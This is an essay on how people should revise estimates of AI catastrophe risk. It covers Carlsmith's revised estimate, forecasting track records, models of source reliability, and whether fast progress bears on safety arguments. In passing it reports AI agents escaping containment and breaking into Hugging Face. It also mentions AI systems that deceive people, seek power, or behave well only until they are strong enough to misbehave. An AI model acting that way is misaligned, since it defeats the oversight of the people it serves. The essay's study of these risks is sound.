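A person travelling down a river in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is 8%. They are 80% sure that they will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which would raise the risk to 10%. They can therefore predict that they will probably become more worried, even though they think they will probably survive. The average of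 the possible later estimates is still 8%, because there is a 20% chance that a sign will reduce the risk to zero.

In the AI version, the waterfall stands for the arrival of advanced AI, and the missing sign stands for progress continuing without a stall. A sceptic who expects advanced AI but thinks it is probably safe may therefore become more worried as it approaches. The size of the increase depends on how likely they thought its arrival was. The table shows people who all think that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built, and that there is no risk if it isn't.

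| Earlier credence that people will build advanced AI | Earlier risk estimate | Risk estimate once its arrival is certain | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 10% | 1.05 times |
| 80% | 8% | 10% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 10 times |

People who doubted that advanced AI would ever exist can raise their estimate of the risk tenfold in response to AI progress without contradicting themselves. People who always expected it have almost no reason to raise theirs, unless they also think that an earlier arrival leaves too little time to prepare.

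The river example works only if the traveller cannot hear how big the waterfall is. If a big waterfall would be audible from the first mile, hearing nothing there is reassuring. A car journey is more like the river with a silent waterfall. The driver's risk of an accident today rises a little as the trip becomes certain and falls as the remaining distance shrinks, but in between there is seldom any warning. Carlsmith accepts that AI could be partly like this, because a system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. But he expects at least some advance clues about the danger, and thinks people should look hard for them.

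He also objects to worriers who use such clues selectively. In 2018 he overheard one say that experimental results could justify more concern, but only theoretical arguments could justify less. This is the same mistake as in the witch trials. If a troubling result from an experiment should raise the estimate, a reassuring result from the same experiment should lower it.

### Deciding in advance what would count

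One way to follow Carlsmith's advice is to write down in advance what one expects and how far each surprise should move the estimate. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a set of forecasts from October 2023, tries this for developments up to the end of 2024. The forecaster expected AI agents to improve and to be frightening when they did. Having tried to allow for this already, the forecaster would become only a little more worried if agents were very good in 2024, and only a little less worried if they were still poor.

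Other events would change the forecaster's estimate more. The forecaster would become considerably more worried if a company that cared less about safety took the lead. A year with more than ten significant advances in alignment research would change the estimate substantially, and a year with fewer than three would change it moderately. With expected progress already in the estimate, the forecaster expected the most important news to be about how seriously companies took the danger and how well alignment research was going.

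The forecaster also thought that declaring an event unimportant in advance may make it harder to change one's mind if the event turns out to matter for unforeseen reasons. For example, the forecaster listed election interference by AI among the things that should make little difference, but accepted that particular circumstances could make it very informative.

### Why Carlsmith rejected his own 5%

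Carlsmith found the same inconsistency in his own work. His 5% estimate implied a risk of only about 8% once people can build powerful planning systems. He was in effect predicting that, when faced with machines better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate also implied that the case for catastrophe would probably look weaker as evidence came in, though he doubts he would have agreed with this if asked at the time. In a note added to the report in May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In the original calculation, greater confidence that people would build the systems could not by itself have raised the estimate that far, so he had almost certainly changed his mind about the danger as well as the timing.

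By the 1/*x* rule, he should have given this doubling at most a 50% chance in 2021. He grants that he may have received enough bad news since then to justify the doubling, but he thinks the simpler explanation is that his first estimate was wrong.

### Abstract belief and gut reaction

Carlsmith blames much of the error on a gap between what he believed and what felt real. When someone first mentioned AI risk to him in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong, but almost nothing came to mind when he tried to picture an AI catastrophe, whereas he could picture the flames and ruined cities of a nuclear war. Many people he met while working on the subject were also persuaded by the arguments yet expected life to continue as normal.

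At first he took this calm as a reason for doubt, since people sometimes sense a flaw that their reasoning has missed. He now gives it less weight, because instinct is a poor guide to things that nobody has experienced. Young men going to war may know the trenches will be horrible and still be unprepared for them. Everyone knows they will die, but a terminal diagnosis can still come as a shock. If people would feel calm about a distant danger whether or not it was real, their calm is hardly evidence of safety.

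The gap can also lead people to change their minds when nothing unexpected has happened. In 2023 researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town resembling the computer game *The Sims*, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that he lived in a simulation, even though a year earlier he would have been very confident that someone would soon build such a thing. A friend had even told him so, and he had agreed.

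In 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, an employee of an AI safety organisation wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. The writer had found the case for catastrophe intellectually convincing in 2022, but it had not felt real. They had put the risk at 5–15%, based on "emotional vibes", and while helping to make a video about the danger had scoffed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during a test. After something close to that happened, the writer came to regard serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, and says the vividness of the incident removed a "protective emotional buffer".

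Carlsmith warns about part of this change, and the writer acknowledges that much of what the incident showed had been obvious to others in the field. But the incident was also real news to the writer, who had considered such an escape ridiculous. It changed the writer's view of how AI companies behave, and the writer had also come to think that society might have far less time to react. Under Carlsmith's rule, these reasons justify a large revision, but not a further one because the danger now feels real. The writer probably could not say how much of the change came from the new information and how much from the feeling.

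Surprise is easier to identify in *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), by a programmer with more than forty years' experience. A year earlier, the writer had thought there was a good chance that language models would stall without a better design. They didn't, and the writer had since used them to make four polished apps without writing any code. The writer also describes being physically shaken by the Hugging Face incident, but the failed prediction about capabilities would justify a change of view even without that reaction.

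### Whether to trust fear at close range

Carlsmith rejected his 5% estimate because he predicted that he would later be frightened, and he raised the estimate to match. This reasoning is sound only if the fear would be well founded, and he recognises that it might not be. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem much more probable once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate before they leave home.

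He nevertheless tends to trust his future self, who will have seen far more evidence. He also thinks some things can be understood properly only up close. For example, a soldier at the front understands what a casualty is better than a journalist who may have the correct count. He wants to treat his reaction to meeting a superintelligent machine as evidence, even if he finds it less frightening than he expected. He adds that people can also react too little up close, because a machine quickly seems less remarkable once it is part of ordinary life.

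The comparison with flying suggests judging a fear by whether being closer provides information, rather than by how strong the fear feels. A nervous passenger learns nothing about crash rates by boarding, but someone who works with a very capable AI system could learn a lot, such as whether it follows instructions when nobody is checking. Fear caused by that knowledge deserves weight in advance, but fear that comes only from seeing how clever the machine is mostly reflects capability, which is not the same as danger. Carlsmith says he would be frightened by a machine that outstrips people in science, strategy and persuasion, which is almost entirely a description of capability. His argument therefore gives him good reason to re-examine the 8%, but it is much weaker support for any particular higher number.

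### When the earlier estimate was simply wrong

The averaging rule applies to people who start with coherent beliefs, and few people do. Carlsmith illustrates this by asking for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. Someone might say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then reconsider and say one in 10<sup>40</sup>. By the 1/*x* rule, an increase of ten billion times should practically never happen. It happens here without any new evidence because the person never had a precise credence and hadn't thought carefully about the first number.

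Estimates of AI risk deserve more respect than that, but many were also made quickly. Carlsmith therefore warns against using the rule to hold down a new estimate. Someone who once put the risk at one in five million might now see AI systems deceiving people and seeking power, and be inclined to say 20%. They might then reason that such a large change is almost impossible and settle on a much lower figure. Carlsmith thinks they should work out what the evidence supports today, and admit the earlier mistake if there was one. He suspects that people fail to do this more out of embarrassment and group loyalty than out of respect for probability theory.

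This concession limits the view considerably. Someone can still be justified in changing their estimate after unsurprising progress if it makes them think properly about the question for the first time. The reasons that now persuade them were available earlier, so the progress itself isn't the evidence, and they should be able to state those reasons without mentioning the new model. Someone who can't do this may only be reacting to how impressive the model is.

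### Forecasts that keep missing in the same direction

People who repeatedly revise in one direction can seem to be refusing to learn. In January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for the year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026). One was about time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. By early March, that prediction already seemed clearly too low. The newsletter's *Hurtling through 2026* revisited the other predictions five months before the year ended, because AI also seemed to have beaten a forecast about publishing in a top mathematics journal, although that case proved more ambiguous.

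A rational forecaster can still make a run of errors like this when the underlying rate of progress is uncertain. Suppose that AI is on either a fast path, with a 70% chance of a major advance each year, or a slow path, with a 30% chance. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely gives the first year's advance a 50% chance. If an advance comes each year, the next three forecasts are 58%, 64% and 67%. If AI is on the fast path, all four forecasts are too low. Yet the forecaster applied Bayes' rule correctly every time and could not have known in the first year whether the forecasts would be too low or too high.

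If the rate of progress also drifts, forecasters never finish learning it. The economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson have shown that this kind of learning can explain why professional forecasts of interest rates missed in the same direction for years. Forecasters who reason correctly but are unsure how interest rates behave over the long run would make much the same errors.

A series of upward revisions therefore does not prove that someone ignored what they already expected. When a whole field revises upwards together, that is also weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks, because everyone in the field is watching the same progress. But once forecasters can see that their errors are all in the same direction, they should account for this in their next forecast, because it is evidence about the rate of progress. Anyone who expects their later risk estimates to be higher on average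 should raise the current one.

Risk estimates can also rise through many small pieces of evidence. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes moving from optimism about AI to extreme concern. Borretti came to believe that people would willingly hand over control to AI, and attributes this to tiny observations that accumulated gradually, such as academics defending AI-written papers and people treating ChatGPT as an oracle. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6. But Borretti's observations may not be independent, since all could follow from AI having become cheap and convenient. Someone who already knew that should have expected most of these observations, and should give them much less weight than the same number of independent ones.

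## The view that people who foresaw fast progress deserve more trust on safety

Fast progress in AI has indirectly made warnings about it more credible to several writers, because the people who gave the warnings had correctly forecast that progress.

One is the former journalist Dylan Matthews. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and was surprised that so many wanted to talk about AI. He worried in a Vox article that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls this a mistake and says he now trusts the people who predicted transformative AI and its dangers "much, much more". He now works for the grant-making organisation that published Carlsmith's report.

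Matthews calls his new rule blunt and applies it cautiously. He does not think he should have adopted these people's exact views about danger, since they disagreed with each other. In 2015 he would have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth. He is now willing to listen to it, though he remains extremely sceptical.

Yudkowsky has made this kind of argument about himself. In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would transform the world, he claimed that events had fit his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, whom he had debated on the subject in 2008. He also claimed that he had judged the importance of advanced AI better than most early effective altruists. He urged Christiano to earn a reputation in the same way, by publishing bold forecasts for the next five years.

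The same argument can be used against people who doubted that progress would be fast. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) replies to the psychologist's reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous, and also lists times since 2019 when he doubted that AI would get much smarter. In 2022, for example, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making GPT-3's mistakes with simple sums.

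### Why outsiders look at past forecasts

Few people can check a safety argument for themselves. Carlsmith's third premise depends on what objectives training produces inside an AI system, and even specialists disagree about that. Nobody can safely wait to see whether a warning is right, because if it is, they will find out through the catastrophe itself. But people can check capability forecasts every year.

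Philosophers disagree about whether people need evidence of this kind before they believe someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that reductionists think trust in what others say must rest on other evidence, such as experience of how often they are right, while anti-reductionists think testimony can justify a belief by itself. But when experts contradict each other, even an anti-reductionist needs some way to choose between them.

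The obvious alternative to checking past forecasts is to trust the people whose claims sound plausible. A simple model from *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, shows what happens then. A listener hears a source make a claim, and knows neither whether the claim is true nor whether the source is reliable. A reliable source always tells the truth. An unreliable source makes the claim with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not it is true. If *h* is the listener's credence in the claim beforehand and *r* is their credence that the source is reliable, then:

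P(source makes the claim) = *h* × *r* + *a* × (1 − *r*)

The first term covers a reliable source reporting the truth, and the second covers an unreliable source that happens to say the same thing. Bayes' rule then changes both credences:

new *r* = *h* × *r* / P(source makes the claim)

new *h* = *h* × (*r* + *a* × (1 − *r*)) / P(source makes the claim)

Suppose the listener thinks a catastrophe is 5% likely and the source is 30% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable source would give the warning half the time. The warning raises the listener's credence in a catastrophe from 5% to 9%, but lowers their credence that the source is reliable from 30% to 4%. Trust rises only if the listener already thinks the claim is more likely to be true than an unreliable source is to make it (*h* > *a*). People who gave an unusual warning early therefore lost credibility by giving it, even if it was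 correct.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated listeners who adjust their trust in this way. They also tested a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be systematically wrong as well as random. After ten reports, listeners who kept adjusting their trust held beliefs about as accurate as those of listeners who never changed it. Merdes and colleagues concluded that neither model solves the problem unless the listener can draw on a record of relevant past successes.

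Judging sources by whether they agree with one's own beliefs can also divide a community. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, ran Olsson's model on networks of 50 communicating agents. At first, agents who adjusted their trust got closer to the truth than agents with fixed trust. But some networks split into lasting opposed camps, even though the agents had no motive to favour either side. This happened because an agent who distrusts a source enough will treat its reports as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

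These results are the best theoretical support for the indirect effect. Worriers and sceptics may never converge if each side judges the other by its conclusions, but both can check whether a model passed a mathematics test by a given year. However, Merdes and colleagues asked for *relevant* past successes, and a correct forecast about mathematics may not be relevant to whether AI will seek power.

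### What one successful forecast is worth

Real forecasters are neither perfect nor random, so a more realistic version of the model needs less extreme numbers. In this invented example, a reliable source's forecasts about AI progress succeed with probability 0.8 and an unreliable source's succeed with probability 0.3. The listener starts with a credence of 0.3 that a particular source is reliable. One forecast then succeeds:

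new reliability = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 0.53

The same source also warns that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The listener would give this warning a credence of 0.5 if they knew the source was reliable about danger, and 0.1 if they knew it was not. Before the successful forecast, their credence in the warning was 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

How much more a listener should now trust the safety warnings of people who foresaw fast progress depends on carry-over, which is how strongly reliability on one question is evidence of reliability on another. Here, it is the share of the increase in their estimated reliability on progress that the listener also applies to danger.

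| Carry-over | Reliability about danger | Credence in the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Half | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Even with full carry-over, one correct forecast about progress raises the listener's credence in the warning by only nine percentage points. More correct forecasts would raise it further, but never above 0.5, because that is how much the listener would believe the warning if they trusted its source completely. To go higher, the listener would have to find the warning itself more plausible for reasons other than the source's forecasts about progress.

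The forecast must also have been difficult. If an unreliable source would have got it right with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, a correct forecast would raise the probability that the source is reliable only from 0.30 to 0.33. Christiano made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought it plausible that they would make the same predictions about the near future, and said that if they did, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and point out how closely the world matched his predictions. An outcome they both expected would not be evidence that either was more reliable than the other.

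### What carry-over depends on

Expertise in one subject may be worthless in another. *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018) gives the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but can't offer guidance on neurosurgery. The pace of AI and its danger are much more closely related than those subjects, but understanding them still takes different knowledge. According to Bregman, the people who foresaw the progress made one spectacularly successful bet. They looked at a graph of AI progress and assumed that the line would keep going up. Someone can predict progress very well this way without knowing what a trained system will try to achieve.

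The accuracy of people's forecasts of AI progress should affect trust in their safety views more when the same reasoning led to both. In 2015, Matthews assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, banks and insurers would be preparing for it and mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings. He took their inaction as a reason to doubt both that powerful AI was coming and that it was worth worrying about. Once powerful AI began to arrive with those institutions still unprepared, their inaction became a much weaker reason to doubt the danger.

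Pinker's case is similar. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to humans to superintelligent machines, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. He uses this argument against predictions of catastrophe, and Alexander thinks it also led Pinker to underestimate each new generation of models. If so, his failed forecasts count against one of his reasons for thinking AI safe, but much less against any other reasons that don't depend on how intelligence works.

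Christiano also pressed Yudkowsky on this connection. He said his view of advanced AI drew on beliefs that also affected his answers to near-term questions, such as where AI companies' profits would come from. He offered to bet on these questions, and thought it was an important difference between them if Yudkowsky's view implied nothing about them. A forecaster who says failed near-term predictions are irrelevant to the larger theory can't also count successful ones in its favour.

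People who were right about one capability forecast may not deserve full trust even on another. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts that the forecasting record seems to favour the people he affectionately calls "the crazy AI people" over many of their critics. But he remains sceptical of their prediction that AI will soon automate its own development, surpass humans at almost everything and transform the world within a few years. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he doubts their view of the speed and scale of the change more than their view of its direction. He also says that they might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

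Madsen and colleagues also separate expertise from honesty. A carpenter with surplus wood to sell may know which wood is suitable and still give false advice. Some critics similarly suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful or to obtain favourable regulation. Accurate forecasts can't settle that suspicion, because a dishonest expert can forecast well. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This is good evidence that they are sincere, though they could still be wrong.

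### Selective quotation

The model assumes that the listener sees all of a source's forecasts, but people usually hear about only a few that somebody chose to mention. Suppose the source in the example made five forecasts, and two succeeded and three failed. The table shows how the listener's credence depends on which forecasts they hear about, assuming full carry-over and no adjustment for the selection.

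| What the listener hears | Reliability | Credence in the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Two successes and three failures | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Two of the failures | 0.03 | 0.11 |

An admirer and a critic could each quote this source accurately and leave listeners with opposite impressions. A listener who suspects the quotes were selected should ask how likely it was that the source had at least two successes to quote. Even an unreliable source that made twenty forecasts would have at least two successes 99% of the time, so hearing about two should leave the listener's credence that the source is reliable at about 0.30, where it started.

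Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, acknowledges that he chose examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky. His examples of overconfidence include Yudkowsky's guess in 1999, at about age twenty, that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Garfinkel accepts that a complete review would leave a better impression, but he thinks his selection is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes and because he only needs to show that the record is mixed. However, a selection of unfavorable examples cannot show how mixed the record is, or whether it is worse than the records of other people who made similarly ambitious predictions.

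Vague predictions make the problem worse. In arguments after the 2021 discussion, one critic said that Yudkowsky's examples didn't amount to a track record because he hadn't stated probabilities that anyone could score. Another participant replied that people who set this standard shouldn't then count failed predictions against him if they were equally vague. That reply is fair, because without a common standard each side can decide afterward which of its opponent's remarks were forecasts.

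Bregman's comparison of two groups of experts also relies on selected examples. His example of the group that keeps being wrong is the technology critic Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Bregman's example of the group that keeps being right is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 correctly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026. Luu's count is far more informative than a couple of quotations, but it covers only one person. Comparing one group's best-known success with the other's worst failure does not show how typical members of the two groups compare.

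A long list of successes can be weaker evidence than it seems. Five independent successes would raise the source's reliability from 0.30 to 0.98. But if the source based all five forecasts on the assumption that one trend would continue, and it did, they are closer to a single success, which raises reliability to 0.53. Bregman says his second group has been right "again and again", but he also attributes its success to one bet.

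### When a bold success is a bad sign

Correctly forecasting an extreme event can even be a reason to trust someone less. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed with a mathematical model that such a forecast can indicate poor judgement, because people who overestimate the chance of extreme events predict them often and are occasionally right. Suppose a big surprise happens, and a careful forecaster had a 5% chance of predicting it while a reckless one had a 30% chance. A listener who thought a forecaster was 30% likely to be careful rather than reckless should lower that to about 7% on learning that the forecaster had predicted the surprise.

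Two laboratory experiments supported the model, as did economists' published forecasts. Denrell and Fang analysed experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal* (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). The forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. Those whose unconventional predictions had come true once or twice were wrong more often than not, but people regarded them as the real sages.

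AI differs from interest rates in that conventional forecasts of AI progress have repeatedly been too low, so the people who expected more were not just waiting for a rare event. The finding is a good reason to distrust anyone whose reputation depends on one dramatic success, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone with a long and complete record.

Aaronson had a similar doubt about the few people who predicted what happened, notably the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *On being wrong about AI*, he writes that they also made many other predictions that seemed absurdly precise, such as that the Singularity, when machine intelligence would transform civilisation, would come around 2045. He took this precision as a sign that they had no sound method. Even with hindsight, he knew of no principle that should have led him to the right forecast.

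Trusting people more because they foresaw fast progress need not increase worry about AI. Kurzweil foresaw it too, and he has long expected the transformation to be mostly good for humanity. Anyone who trusts forecasters for this reason should give more weight to his optimism as well as to other forecasters' fears.

### Many warnings, one argument

The example so far involves one source, but the public hears from many. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely, and each expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five independent warnings would have a combined ratio of 32 and raise the estimate to 78%. If all five experts were repeating an argument from the same book without having checked it, their warnings would count as one and raise the estimate to only 18%. Real cases lie between these extremes, because experts who learn an argument from someone else usually examine it to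 some extent.

Independence matters most when a claim sounds strange. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, analyses how an unlikely report from several independent witnesses can be more convincing than a more plausible one. If five people who have never met each pick the same person from a crowd of thousands, they are very unlikely to have been guessing. If they had talked beforehand, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

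Ordinary people seem to reason roughly like this. Madsen and colleagues asked 100 people to imagine economists on television who were completely certain that the stock market would crash within six months, an event with a historical probability of 5%. After the first economist spoke, participants thought a crash more likely but trusted the economist less. As other economists agreed, trust in the first one recovered. It fell again when participants learned that the economists had all attended the same school and used the same economic models.

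Many of the people who warn about AI have read the same few authors and often work together. Garfinkel worries about "deference cascades", in which people adopt a high risk estimate from someone who had adopted it from someone else. A listener who counts each of these people separately counts the original estimate several times. The signatures of the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are stronger evidence than one employee's signature would be, but weaker than 1,386 independent opinions.

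When people give the same warning because they accept the same argument, the strength of their case depends on that argument. If the argument is sound, everyone who accepted it is right, but adding more people who accept it does little to test whether it is sound.

People also choose whether to enter the field. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 young researchers think powerful AI is coming soon and will be dangerous. Half of these 100 go into AI safety, along with 2% of the other 900. The field then has 68 members, and about three-quarters of them are worried, compared with a tenth of the original group, even though nobody was dishonest or changed their mind. Garfinkel suspects that this kind of selection makes the average estimate among people who have thought hard about AI risk too high.

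The same selection effect can make the AI safety field look better at forecasting than it is. People who expected AI to stall had little reason to work on its dangers, so when AI advanced quickly, most members of the field could truthfully say they had expected it. Their success would then partly reflect who joined the field rather than forecasting skill. It would also be weak evidence that they judge danger well, because they joined believing both that AI would advance quickly and that it would be dangerous, and only the first belief has been clearly tested.

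Asking people outside the field helps with this problem. Alexander points out that in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, over half of the 1,580 researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Most were academics with no company affiliation. They are a much better sample than the staff of safety organisations, though many may have heard the same arguments. Those who worry may also be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI.

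### Earned trust and the halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's opinion of them in unrelated respects. People made a similar mistake when they regarded the economic forecasters as sages, because they overestimated how accurate the forecasters were in their own subject. A halo around AI forecasters would involve the further mistake of assuming that skill at forecasting AI progress extends to judging danger.

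Trust that comes from a halo effect may feel just like earned trust to the listener. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would reduce the trust. Earned trust should fall if the listener learns that the successful forecast was easy, that the source also made many failed ones, or that the warning rests on a different kind of reasoning from the forecast. If none of these would make a difference, the listener is probably responding to an impression of brilliance. The same test applies to sceptics who have lost credibility, because a critic who was wrong about chatbots may still have found a real flaw in an argument about power-seeking.

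The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this kind of scorekeeping overlooks the main reason to defer to someone. In a reply to Garfinkel, he argued that people with original ideas will always have mixed records, and that people with spotless records have often made no large claims. He would use a thinker's record mainly to decide which ideas deserve serious attention. In his view, people should still give considerable weight to Yudkowsky's general worldview, correcting for overconfidence if he tends to be overconfident.

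Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but denied that this makes his probability estimates more accurate than those of other researchers. Someone can be the first to notice a danger and still greatly overestimate it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that these probabilities affect how money should be spent. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would cause human extinction helps in only one future out of 10,000, and almost all the money for pandemic prevention should go to AI instead. If the figure is 50%, pandemic prevention keeps half its value. A funder choosing between these estimates needs much stronger evidence from a forecaster's record than a reader does when deciding whose argument to study first.

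## The view that safety arguments must be judged apart from the speed of progress

Someone can accept every forecast of rapid AI progress and still ask why the resulting systems would be dangerous. People who ask this agree that a shorter timeline raises the estimated risk by making advanced AI more likely to exist. But they deny that it is a reason to expect AI to seek power or people to fail to stop it. In their view, the arguments for those claims should hold up just as well if AI were fifty years away.

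The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, apply the same standard to news that seems to favour their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had moved towards that view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that these readers might not have understood it. A stall in AI progress would postpone any danger without showing that it was imaginary.

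The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the pace of progress more weight, arguing in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and what they expect it to be able to do. If so, agreeing on those forecasts would settle most of the argument about safety. But in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Ege Erdil put them at about 20%, yet they agreed that the difference was not huge. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and about whether it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice, which are questions that knowing when such AIs will arrive could not settle.

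### Less time to prepare

The main reply is that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to solve the safety problems. Samuel Hammond, whose statement Mowshowitz quotes, points out that slow human work between model releases has so far given researchers time to test each model and society time to adapt. If AI takes over its own development, he expects that jumps in capability that used to take three to six months will happen at least once a day.

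In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year unless AI development slows down. He also thought no single current approach was more likely than not to let people control such a system. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

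The reply is correct as far as it goes. To see how far that is, it helps to split the chance of catastrophe once advanced AI exists into two parts:

risk once AI exists ≈ P(safety problems unsolved when it arrives) × P(catastrophe, given that they are unsolved)

The speed of progress affects how likely it is that safety problems are still unsolved. In an invented example, fast progress raises that chance from 40% to 90%, and two readers disagree about how bad it would be if the problems were unsolved.

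| Reader's chance of catastrophe if the problems are unsolved | Risk with slow progress | Risk with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Both readers should more than double their estimates, but the second reader's should still be low. Faster progress multiplies the danger a person already sees in an unsolved problem, so it makes little difference to someone who sees almost none. It also has less effect on people who never expected the problems to be solved in time. Christiano's one in three is a forecast about capabilities, while his doubts about the current approaches are a claim about safety, which he would have to defend even if superintelligence were decades away.

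Fast progress may also shorten the time that preparation takes. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, listed what he would do with more time. Some of it, such as building up independent auditors and giving them practice, probably takes years however good AI becomes. But he also wanted to automate alignment research, which better AI would speed up. Christiano hopes that AIs will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion.

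Progress can prompt people to act, too. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, followed a group of worried experts during a two-month project in 2023. Six of them lowered their risk estimates, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

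### Understanding an argument and trusting its author

If safety arguments need their own support, a reader who can assess one has little use for its author's forecasting record. Yudkowsky defended the general principle in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), long before he urged Christiano to build a reputation through bold forecasts. Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should at first believe the geologist more. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist's reputation gives him at most a minor advantage.

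Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. A claim's truth tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, but a listener who already knows the arguments learns nothing more from the belief:

P(truth, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(truth, given the argument)

He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and, while on, makes the pavement 90% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change that estimate. The sprinkler "screens off" the night in the same way that the argument screens off the expert.

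By this reasoning, someone who fully understood Carlsmith's six premises and the evidence for them would learn nothing about their truth from hearing that his supporters had foreseen GPT-4. But hardly any reader understands them that well. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, for two reasons. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, so a beginner's argument may look complete when it isn't. And judging whether one step follows from another can take intuition that comes only with decades of experience.

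Both apply to AI safety. A reader can easily follow the claim that developers don't directly control the objectives that training produces, without knowing how often the result would be dangerous. Suppose an argument deserves a credence of 50% if it has no hidden flaw and 5% if it has one. If the reader thinks a flaw is 20% likely when a respected researcher makes the argument and 40% likely when a stranger does, the argument deserves a credence of 41% from the researcher and 32% from the stranger. The researcher's standing raises the credence by nine percentage points, but it would make no difference if the reader could tell whether the argument had a flaw.

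The people with relevant authority are those who would know about a flaw in a safety argument, such as researchers who study what training does to a model. Being right about the speed of AI progress is weak evidence of that knowledge. Even specialists have less authority than Yudkowsky's geologist, because nobody has decades of experience with systems more capable than people.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he was more anxious about climate change, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought far less about AI. He did not know how worried he ought to be, and took this as a reason to think about the question himself. Jacob Tsimerman had prompted the post by announcing, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. Tsimerman gave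 two separate reasons: he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, and he feared that AI might kill everyone.

### Where superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree

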